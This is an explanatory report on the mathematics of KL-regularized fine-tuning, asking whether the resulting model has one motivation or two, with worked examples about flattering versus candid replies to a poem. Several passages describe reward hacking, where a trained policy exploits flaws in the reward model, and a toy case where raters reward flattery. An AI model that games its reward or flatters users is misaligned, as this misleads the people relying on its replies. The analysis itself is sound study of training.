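# Does the optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning hold one motivation or two?

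## What is KL-regularized fine-tuning, and what is being asked about it?

KL-regularized fine-tuning is a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training. Developers give each of the model's replies a numerical score, called the reward, and change the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. They also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from the one they started with. This departure is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The method is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's judgements of which replies are better. The question here is whether the resulting model has one motivation or two that can conflict.

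Given a prompt and the reply so far, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats until the reply ends. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these token probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all the replies it could produce. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives probabilities to actions is called a "policy", and here the actions are replies.

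In this report, the "base distribution", written π₀, means the probabilities the model gives to replies just before reward training begins. Engineers call it the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, credits it with fluency, the habit of following instructions and a rough sense of which replies are reasonable. Strictly, a base model has learned only to predict text from a large corpus, while reward training often starts from a model that has also learned to imitate sample answers. The difference matters little to the argument.

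### How reward changes a model

The reward for a reply y is a number r(y), higher for better replies. It also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of replies to score the one people preferred higher. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a verifiable reward, which comes from a checker that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code.

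In training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model or checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters. The direction of the adjustment follows a standard formula, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives as the average, over sampled replies, of r(y)·∇log π(y). Here ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make reply y more probable, and the reward r(y) sets how far to move. Most programs first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of all the replies to the same prompt. Replies that score above the average then become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. The reward affects the model by setting the size and sign of each parameter change, so the model need not read it.

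If fine-tuning maximizes reward alone, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, or shares it among the replies that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even if the reward captured exactly what people want, because any probability on a lower-scoring reply reduces the average reward. In practice the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, and the paper lists cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

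Rewards are also imperfect. A policy trained hard to score well tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. In extreme cases, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy may repeat text, suddenly switch languages, produce many special characters, or give mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in a badly wrong answer.

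### The penalty

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base distribution is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all replies. For each reply one takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then the logarithm of that ratio, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

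Suppose that someone shows a model a poem and asks for an opinion, and that only two replies are possible, frank criticism and lavish praise. The base distribution gives criticism 0.9 and praise 0.1. After some training the policy gives each of them 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though engineers often call it one. When the new policy comes first, as it does here, the divergence increases most when probability moves to replies that were unlikely under the base model. A policy that always praised the poem would have a divergence of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for one that always criticized it.

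Developers subtract this quantity from the expected reward. The training objective is

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's own replies and β, a coefficient that developers set, is the price in reward of one unit of divergence. Let the reward be 1 for praise and 0 for criticism, as it might be if the people who compared replies had a weakness for compliments. Three policies then score as follows.

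| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the base (10% praise) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Praise half the time | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Always praise | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

With the higher weight on the KL penalty, the even split does best of the three, and constant flattery does worse than no training. With the lower weight, constant flattery does best.

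In practice, the training program estimates the KL divergence from replies sampled from the current policy instead of summing over every possible reply. For each sampled token, it subtracts the log probability under a frozen copy of the starting model from the log probability under the current policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the penalty applies to each token and the reward comes at the end of the reply. The frozen copy takes up memory, which can be reason enough to omit the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and mathematics problems, reports leaving out the penalty because the two models together would not fit on the hardware.

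### Why developers added it

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the penalty several purposes, among them keeping replies varied and preventing reward hacking. A short identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out as a lemma, makes the first of these easier to see and brings in fluency as well:

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y)·log π₀(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability, so this term favours variety. The other term is the average log-probability of the policy's replies under the base distribution. It favours text that is likely under the base, which is usually fluent because the base was trained on much competent writing. The best policy therefore gives some probability to every reply that has nonzero probability under the base.

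With a weak penalty, however, the optimum can keep very little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when β is, for example, 0.001, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability, and the best policy has in effect one reply. Variety depends on the size of β, but a large β has drawbacks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is reasonably capable, but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training tasks, and that it can hinder learning when the base model is weak.

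The KL penalty protects against reward hacking indirectly. A reward model is more reliable on text like the text it learned from, and staying near the base keeps the policy in that region. But the penalty doesn't distinguish improvements from other departures, so in the poem example it would slow a drift toward better criticism as well as a drift toward flattery. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training toward regions where the reward is more accurate did better than a KL penalty across a range of experiments.

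As of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, according to Lambert's textbook. Training for reasoning often omits it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, found that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero when training agents to work in a computer terminal. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He adds that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models, though they can still be over-optimized. In the first draft of the terminal tasks, which was later repaired, a judge model rated 76 percent of the checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution. Some recent methods limit a different kind of drift. For example, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*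 (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that restricts how far an update can move the policy from the version that generated the current batch of replies. That version changes as training proceeds, so the restriction exerts no lasting pull toward π₀. The puzzle below concerns models whose training did include the penalty.

### The puzzle

Researchers often describe this kind of training as a contest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that maximizing reward creates a pressure toward collapse, and that the KL term "merely opposes this pressure". On this description, one force pulls the model toward reward, another pulls it toward the base model, and β determines where they balance.

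Up to a constant, the same objective equals −β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reward-tilted optimum π*, the distribution one gets by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one. Maximizing reward minus the penalty is therefore the same task as matching a single target distribution. Korbak and colleagues prefer this description, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adopting it for reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues also show that one can fold the penalty into the reward by scoring each reply as r(y) + β·log(π₀(y)/π(y)). The objective is then formally just expected reward, although, unusually, this reward changes whenever the policy does. All three descriptions have the same optimal policy.

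In the poem example with β = 0.5, that policy praises the poem about 45 percent of the time. One observer might describe the finished model as drawn to flattery but held back by the frankness it had before fine-tuning. Another might say that it has a single tendency, to flatter 45 percent of the time, and that the two pulls only describe how it acquired that tendency. Both observers would predict the same replies with the same frequencies.

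In this report, a motivation is a state of an agent that disposes it toward some actions or outcomes and helps explain what it does. This minimal definition does not require feeling or awareness, and theories of motivation differ on what else to require. An agent has a motivational conflict when it has two motivations at the same time that favour incompatible actions. A woman who wants to tell her friend the truth about his poem, and also wants to spare his feelings, has a motivational conflict if she cannot do both. A critic who wants only to please, but finds compliments tedious to write, may hesitate just as long without being in conflict in this sense, because the tedium might be only a drawback of getting what he wants. Someone whose teachers once disagreed about how frank a critic should be need not have conflicting motivations himself.

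That last case shows why the training objective does not settle the question. The training program contains the reward and the penalty as separate terms, with a coefficient that sets their relative weight. But the finished model may not contain a state corresponding to each term, and even if it does, those states may not count as motivations.

The first of four candidate answers is that the model has two motivations, one to give the kind of reply that earned reward and one to reply as the base model did. On this view, the two conflict whenever the best-rewarded reply is rare for the base model, and the 45 percent is a compromise between them.

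The second view is that the model has one motivation, a disposition to give each reply with the probability π* assigns it. On this view, "base" and "reward" name two steps in producing that disposition, or two factors in a convenient formula for it.

A third answer is that the model has only one motivation, which came from the reward. On this view, what remains of the base distribution is more like a habit, a belief about which replies are normal, or a penalty for departing from them. The motivation and this remnant could then push a reply's probability in opposite directions without any conflict between motivations, as the critic's tedium and wish to please do.

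The fourth is that there is no fact of the matter, because the probabilities fit each of the other accounts and nothing else about the model favours one of them. The number of motivations then depends on how one describes the model.

Anyone who argues that there is a tradeoff inside the model also has to address the fact that the developers set its exchange rate, β, before training began. It is not obvious that a rate set this way can be the model's own.

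## What does the optimal policy look like?

Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a weak poem. There are three possible replies: a flattering one, a mixed one that admires an image but criticizes the rhymes, and a blunt one. The base distribution leans toward flattery, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The people who compared replies preferred candour, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

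The reward-tilted optimum multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

At β = 1 the three multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Their sum, 2.15, is the normalizer Z, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The mixed reply is now the most probable, although flattery is the most probable under the base distribution and bluntness has the highest reward.

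### Why no other policy does better

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that this policy is the best one by expanding the divergence KL(π‖π*). One can reach the same result by first taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z.

The first term on the right is the log-ratio of the reply. Now take any policy π and put this expression in place of r in the training objective. Both the reward and the penalty become averages over π's replies, and the base probabilities cancel:

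E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

= β·log Z + β·Σ π(y)·[log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

= β·log Z − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π*(y))

= β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy. The divergence KL(π‖π*) is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the only policy that reaches the maximum score, β·log Z.

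In the poem example at β = 1, that maximum is log 2.15, or 0.77. The untrained base model scores 0.50, and its divergence from π* is 0.27. A policy that is always blunt scores −0.30, and its divergence from π* is 1.07. In both cases the score and the divergence add up to 0.77.

The proof assumes that β is positive, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the policy may be any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and by the same identity, the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

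Computing Z for real text is impractical because it is an average over every reply the base model could write. But Z cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their log-ratios. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. In the poem example, the log-ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the three rewards minus 0.77. Someone who had both the base model and the optimum could therefore recover the rewards for each prompt up to an added constant, which has no effect on π*.

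### A product of experts

The formula for π* is an instance of a product of experts, a way of combining models that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in the 1990s. As Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, defines it, one multiplies the scores that several models (the experts) give to an item, and divides by the sum of such products over all items. An expert's score has to be positive, but it need not be a probability. The factor exp(r/β) therefore qualifies, though it exceeds 1 whenever the reward is positive. (One can also read the same product as a Bayesian prior multiplied by a likelihood.)

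Hinton (1999) explains in *Products of Experts* that an item gets a low probability if it satisfies one expert's constraint but violates another's. One of his examples is a model of sentences in which one expert checks that the tenses agree and another checks that subject and verb agree in number.

The more familiar way to combine distributions is a mixture, which averages them. In the poem example at β = 1, rescaling the reward factor to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.09 for flattery, 0.24 for the mixed reply and 0.67 for bluntness. An equal mixture of this distribution and the base gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.38, so the mixed reply is the least likely, whereas in the product it is the most likely. One can sample from the mixture by tossing a coin to pick one of the two distributions and then drawing a reply from it, so each reply has a single source. The model would flatter mostly when the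 coin picked the base and be blunt mostly when it picked the reward distribution. The product has no such step, because both factors affect the probability of every reply, and so no reply comes from one factor alone.

Hinton describes a slow but correct way to sample from a product. Each expert draws an item independently, and all of them redraw until their items match. In the poem example, the two draws would match about 19 percent of the time, and the matching replies would follow π* exactly. A machine that worked this way would contain two separate parts, one for the base and one for the reward. A single network without such parts could produce the same replies with the same frequencies, so the product form does not determine what produces them.

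Multiplication also lets the base distribution rule out a reply entirely. If one expert's score for an item is zero, the product is zero whatever the other scores are. Hinton (2013), in *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, calls this a veto. Suppose a fourth reply to the poem, a parody in the same metre, has a base probability of zero and a reward of 1,000. Zero times exp(1,000) is still zero, so the optimal policy never writes the parody. The penalty leads to the same result, because any policy that gave the parody a positive probability would have an infinite divergence from the base. A finite reward, however low, can make a reply rare but cannot rule it out, because exp(r/β) stays above zero.

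Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability, so exact zeros are rare in practice, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. For a reply with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ to become as likely as one at 0.1, its reward must be about 44 points higher at β = 1, or 4.4 points higher at β = 0.1. The model would also have to generate the reply during training before any reward could reinforce it.

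The exponential form and the strict veto both result from the usual direction of the KL penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also derives the optimum for a penalty of β·KL(π₀‖π), which swaps the two distributions. For replies that the base can produce, the optimal probabilities are β·π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the policy's total probability one. This policy can also give probability to a reply that the base would never write, if that reply has a higher reward than anything the base can produce.

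### How β changes the balance

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. With the poem's rewards fixed at 0, 1 and 2, the optimum changes with β as follows.

| β | Flattering | Mixed | Blunt | Average reward | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
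| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

(The zeros and ones in the last row are rounded: every reply keeps some probability.)

When β is very large, every multiplier is close to 1 and the optimum is close to the base. When β is very small, the reply with the highest reward has nearly all the probability. If several replies tie for the highest reward, they share it in proportion to their base probabilities.

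To find where one reply overtakes another, it helps to write the formula as a rule about odds:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Under the optimal policy, replies a and b are equally likely when a's reward exceeds b's by β times the amount by which b's log probability under the base model exceeds a's. The base model gives the flattering reply twice as often as the mixed one, but the mixed reply earns one more point of reward, so the two are equally likely at β = 1/log 2, or about 1.44. The base model gives the mixed reply three times as often as the blunt one, but the blunt reply earns one more point than the mixed one, so those two are equally likely at β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. Between 0.91 and 1.44, the mixed reply is the most likely.

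GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same rule in a small simulation. One group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a log base probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log base probability of about −5.95. The rule predicts that the better-rewarded group becomes more likely than the other once β falls below about 0.13. In the simulation, this happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

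The mixed reply's lead is partly a compromise between flattery and candour, but the mixed reply never has more than 38 percent of the probability at any β. Even at that peak, the model flatters or is blunt most of the time. A person torn between kindness and honesty might give the mixed reply every time. At β = 1 that policy would score −0.20, worse than leaving the base unchanged. Its average reward is 1.00, but always giving one reply departs so far from the base that its divergence is 1.20. The optimum spreads its probability over all three replies, which gives it a slightly higher average reward of 1.06 and a divergence of only 0.30.

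For any β, no policy with the same average reward as π* is closer to the base. Such a policy would have a smaller penalty and the same reward, so it would score higher than π*, but the derivation shows that no policy does.

### When replies are simply right or wrong

A verifiable reward is often 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Every correct reply then has the same multiplier, exp(1/β), and every wrong reply has a multiplier of 1. If the base model is correct with probability A, the optimum is correct with probability

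A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β)).

As β falls toward zero, the total probability of correct replies approaches 1. Their relative frequencies never change, because they all share one multiplier. The limit is the base distribution restricted to correct replies, with each one's base probability divided by A.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* has an example with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A checker accepts only the first three. Restricting the base to these and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. In this limit the reward determines which outputs remain, and their relative frequencies come from the base. Korbak and colleagues discuss applying such a filter directly to a dialogue system that must never swear. The filter multiplies the base probability of each reply by 1 if the reply is acceptable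 and by 0 if it is not.

As β approaches zero, the base matters only among outputs with the same reward, much as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. The base may well give a wrong output more probability than a correct one (in the example, its two most likely outputs both fail the check), but in the limit this has no effect. Correct outputs all receive the same reward, so among them the reward doesn't pull against the base. The optimum is therefore poorly described as a compromise between two forces.

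A very small β is still different from no penalty. When β is zero, every policy that is always correct scores 1, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. When β is positive, the restricted base scores highest among these policies because it diverges least from the base. Its divergence is −log A, or 2.30 if A is 0.1.

The optimum's accuracy is also hard to predict from β alone, because it depends on the base model's accuracy too. An optimum that is correct 90 percent of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is correct 10 percent of the time, and about 0.46 if it is correct half the time. If the base model is already correct 90 percent of the time, no finite β gives exactly 90 percent, because any reward would raise the accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests that developers choose a target accuracy and calculate β from it.

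### How much variety the optimum keeps

Reward-trained models often give less varied replies than the models they started from. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the training target itself has little variety, so even perfect training would produce a model with a narrow range of replies.

When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward greatly change the odds between replies. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward reply by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

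When two correct replies earn equal reward, the odds between them stay exactly as they were in the base model, whatever β is. If the base model produces one valid proof a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two proofs.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either the number 1 or the number 2, with a reward of 1 for either. They tried several values of β and repeated the runs with different random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

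This result goes further than the theory behind it, because with equal rewards the exact optimum keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless the base model almost never produced a 2, a run that stops producing it has lost variety that the optimum still contains. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make the same distinction in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They write that the ideal optimum preserves the ratios between equally correct replies, and they attribute the narrowing seen in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimization process. In their toy problem with 100 actions and two separate regions that earned the same reward, a standard reinforcement learning method kept both regions for every positive β they tried.

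*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds another cause, the limits of what a model can represent. Its toy model writes sequences of three symbols, and a checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it picks the last without access to the first. It can still pass the check by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.05 it put 99.3 percent on a single sequence. The restricted base would have given about half its probability to the six valid sequences that don't repeat one symbol throughout.

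The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure variety differently. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as varied only if every high-reward reply has a high probability. A target that keeps the base model's uneven proportions among correct replies fails this standard, even though it is as varied among those replies as the base model. Their argument about equal rewards is right by this standard, but equal rewards can't explain why trained models often become less varied than the base model. That narrowing must come from either small differences in reward or a failure to reach the optimum.

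Their remedy changes the rewards. They pick one good reply as an anchor, and give every other good reply the anchor's reward plus β times the amount by which the anchor's log base probability exceeds that reply's. This cancels the differences in base probability among good replies, so the optimum makes them all equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The optimum is still a base distribution times an exponential of the reward, but the reward now includes a correction for those differences.

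A reward can also strengthen the base's preferences. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) consider a model whose reward for a reply is the reply's log-probability under the base. The optimum is then the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. With the poem's base probabilities and β = 1, flattery rises from 0.60 to 0.78, the mixed reply falls to 0.20, and bluntness falls to 0.02. Training still has a reward, a penalty and a coefficient, but the base and the reward rank every pair of replies the same way.

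### One token at a time

So far we have treated each reply as a single choice. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and the optimum takes a different form at the token level.

To find how often the optimum begins with a certain prefix (the opening tokens of a reply), one adds up the optimal probabilities of all the replies that begin that way. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the result: the probability is proportional to the prefix's starting probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the starting model might continue. It is convenient to turn this average back into units of reward:

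V(prefix) = β·log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the base model's continuations of the prefix. For an empty prefix, V is β·log Z. For a complete reply, it is the reward itself. The optimal probability of the next token is then

π*(token | prefix) = π₀(token | prefix)·exp([V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)]/β).

A token becomes more likely than under the base model if it raises V, and less likely if it lowers V. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) shows that the logarithms of the token ratios over a whole reply sum to r/β − log Z, which is the log-ratio of the reply. *From r to Q* (2024) derives a token-level version of direct preference optimization from the same kind of relation.

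The derivation above also shows that V(prefix) is the best score any policy can reach from that prefix onward, counting the reward and the penalties still to come. β·log Z is the same quantity at the start of a reply. V(prefix) lies between the average and the highest reward of the base's continuations, close to the average when β is large and close to the highest when β is small.

Suppose that in the poem example the flattering and mixed replies both begin with "Lovely", and the blunt one begins with "Frankly". The base model says "Lovely" 90 percent of the time, and then flatters two times in three. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) after "Lovely" is (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·2.72 ≈ 1.57, so V is 0.45. After "Frankly" only the blunt reply is possible, so V is 2. At the start of the reply, V is 0.77. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of "Lovely" by exp(0.45 − 0.77) ≈ 0.73, which lowers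 it from 0.90 to 0.66, and raises "Frankly" from 0.10 to 0.34. After "Lovely", it shifts probability from flattery to the mixed reply, which now has a 58 percent chance. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for the flattering, mixed and blunt replies, as before.

Choosing tokens in this way requires information about text that the model has not yet written. Tomihari and Sato prove this for the optimum whose reward is the base's own log-probability. Raising each next-token probability to the same power generally does not sample from that optimum. In the poem example at β = 1, this shortcut would produce "Lovely" 98.8 percent of the time, while the exact optimum produces it 97.8 percent of the time. They differ because the probability after "Lovely" divides between two replies, whereas "Frankly" leads to only one. A network that matched π* exactly would need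 next-token probabilities that reflected such facts, whether or not any part of it calculated V.

The token-level form also makes the two factors harder to separate. For whole replies, the second factor, exp(r/β), depends only on the reward and the coefficient, though the result can be factored in other ways. For single tokens, the second factor also depends on the base model, because it contains V, an average over what the base model would write next.

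Suppose the base model still opens with "Lovely" 90 percent of the time but then flatters nine times in ten. The rewards are unchanged, but V after "Lovely" falls from 0.45 to 0.16, and the optimum opens with "Lovely" 59 percent of the time instead of 66. So if the preference for "Frankly" is attributed to a motivation that came from the reward, its strength still depends on how the base model usually finishes a reply that begins with "Lovely".

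## Do reward and penalty still pull against each other at the optimum?

While training is running, they do. For each sampled reply, the training program takes the direction that would make the reply more probable, ∇log π(y), and multiplies it by a coefficient with two parts:

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that the second part gives the correct gradient of the KL penalty. They call it a "linear restoring force" because it grows in proportion to how far the reply's log-probability has moved from its base value. It makes replies less likely if they have become more common than under the base model, and more likely if they have become rarer.

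Only differences between coefficients matter. Probabilities sum to one, so adding the same number to every coefficient leaves the average update unchanged. We can therefore subtract from each part its average over the policy's replies. The table shows the results at β = 1 for the blunt reply to the weak poem, the reply with the highest reward and the lowest base probability.

| Policy (flattering / mixed / blunt) | Push from reward | Push from penalty | Net push on the blunt reply |
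|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 (the base) | +1.50 | 0.00 | +1.50 |
| 0.44 / 0.36 / 0.20 | +1.24 | −0.63 | +0.61 |
| 0.28 / 0.38 / 0.34 (the optimum) | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | +0.40 | −0.84 | −0.44 |

At the base model, the penalty does not push back. As blunt replies become more common, the average reward rises, so a blunt reply exceeds the average by less and the push from reward weakens. Meanwhile, the penalty begins to push back, and beyond the optimum its push is stronger than the reward's.

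A penalty in the code does not guarantee such a push. Liu and colleagues examine one implementation that estimates the KL divergence correctly, but its gradient does not depend on the base model and averages to zero. When they trained a small mathematics model with it, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Another version, used in GRPO, replaces log(π/π₀) with 1 − π₀/π, which never exceeds 1 however common a reply becomes. In the poem example, the pushes would then balance with the blunt reply at 48 percent instead of 34.

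### Equal for every reply

Rearranging the formula for π* shows that at the optimum the coefficient is the same for every reply:

r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = β·log Z.

In the poem example at β = 1, all three replies come to 0.77, the maximum score found earlier. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) calls this constant the optimal value of the prompt.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues reach the same condition by differentiating the objective with respect to each reply's probability while holding the total at one. If one reply had a higher coefficient than another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective, so the coefficients must be equal under the best policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective is strictly concave, so only one policy can meet this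 condition.

At the optimum, the net push is zero on each reply, which is a stronger condition than a zero average. Pushes are measured from their average, so they average to zero throughout training. Even at the base, the net pushes of −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 average to zero when weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the gradient so that each reply has its own residual, β·log(π(y)/π*(y)), which measures how far the reply's probability is above or below its optimal value. At the optimum every residual is zero.

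### A stalemate or a settled state?

The two pushes of 0.94 in the table suggest that the reward still pushes the probability of the blunt reply up and the penalty still pushes it down, with equal strength. Gravity and a spring act on a hanging weight in the same way, and the weight falls if someone cuts the spring.

On the other interpretation, the optimum is a settled state, like lukewarm water made by mixing hot and cold water. The hot and cold water explain its temperature, but the mixture has no hot part held back by a cold part.

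One way to decide between them is to take away one of the two terms and see whether anything moves. Suppose developers reach the optimum, set β to zero and go on training. The push from reward now has no opposition, and the policy moves toward constant bluntness. If they remove the reward instead, the penalty returns the policy to the base. So while the program is running, the stalemate interpretation is right. (Philosophers dispute whether component forces exist in addition to their resultant, but here the program does compute two separate quantities, and removing either has an effect.)

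After training, the same test gives the opposite result. When a user asks about a poem, nothing computes a reward or compares the reply with the frozen copy of the base model, so developers could delete the reward model and the copy without changing any reply. A stalemate between reward and penalty would therefore have ended with the training run. Even during the run, the two terms changed the model's parameters only after it had written its replies. The same is true if developers keep training a model after release, which *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on how training selects among possible motivations, describes as quite plausible.

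The settled-state interpretation is therefore the better one for a finished model, but it implies only that the reward and the penalty no longer pull. The network might still contain one state that makes candour more likely and another that makes flattery more likely, and both might be active whenever someone submits a poem. The equalization result can't exclude this, because it relates output probabilities to two training terms and doesn't describe how the network produces those probabilities.

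### Does a single objective mean a single motivation?

A quick argument for one motivation is that training maximizes one number, so a model that maximizes it perfectly has only one thing to aim at.

The mathematics seems to support this. Maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing a single divergence, KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target policy. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou et al., 2026) analyses training in these terms. By this measure the optimum cannot be improved, because its divergence from the target is zero. But the same policy looks like a compromise when measured by reward and closeness to the base, since some policies earn more reward and others stay closer to the base.

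One can also gather the two terms into a single reward. Splitting the penalty, as before, into the policy's entropy H(π) and an average log-probability under the base turns the objective into

E[r + β·log π₀] + β·H(π).

Unlike the folded reward of Korbak and colleagues, r + β·log π₀ stays fixed as the policy changes. For the poem at β = 1, it is −0.51 for flattery, −0.20 for the mixed reply and −0.30 for bluntness. A policy that maximized only this reward would always give the mixed reply. The entropy bonus spreads the optimum over all three replies.

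In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive this form but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose the base policy is itself the optimum for some earlier reward r₀, with an entropy bonus of the same size. Then β·log π₀ equals r₀ up to a constant, and the single reward is r₀ + r. They conclude that training optimizes "a trade-off between basic and add-on task on a reward level". The assumption about the base policy is strong for a language model, whose base distribution came largely from imitating text. One can always satisfy it by defining r₀ as β·log π₀, but this only relabels the base policy.

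Wang and colleagues also give log π₀ and the entropy separate coefficients, which are equal under the KL penalty. The same objective can therefore be written with one, two or three terms, so the number of terms doesn't by itself determine the number of motivations.

A sum can combine aims that compete. Someone choosing between jobs might score each one by its salary plus some multiple of its free time, and take the job with the highest total. She maximizes one number, but she wants both money and time, and these wants conflict when a job has high pay and long hours. Human choice may work like this in general. In slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, de Font Reaulx cites evidence that minds have simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. If so, that gives us little reason to deny that people have conflicting desires.

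The reward r can itself be a mixture, even without a penalty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else.

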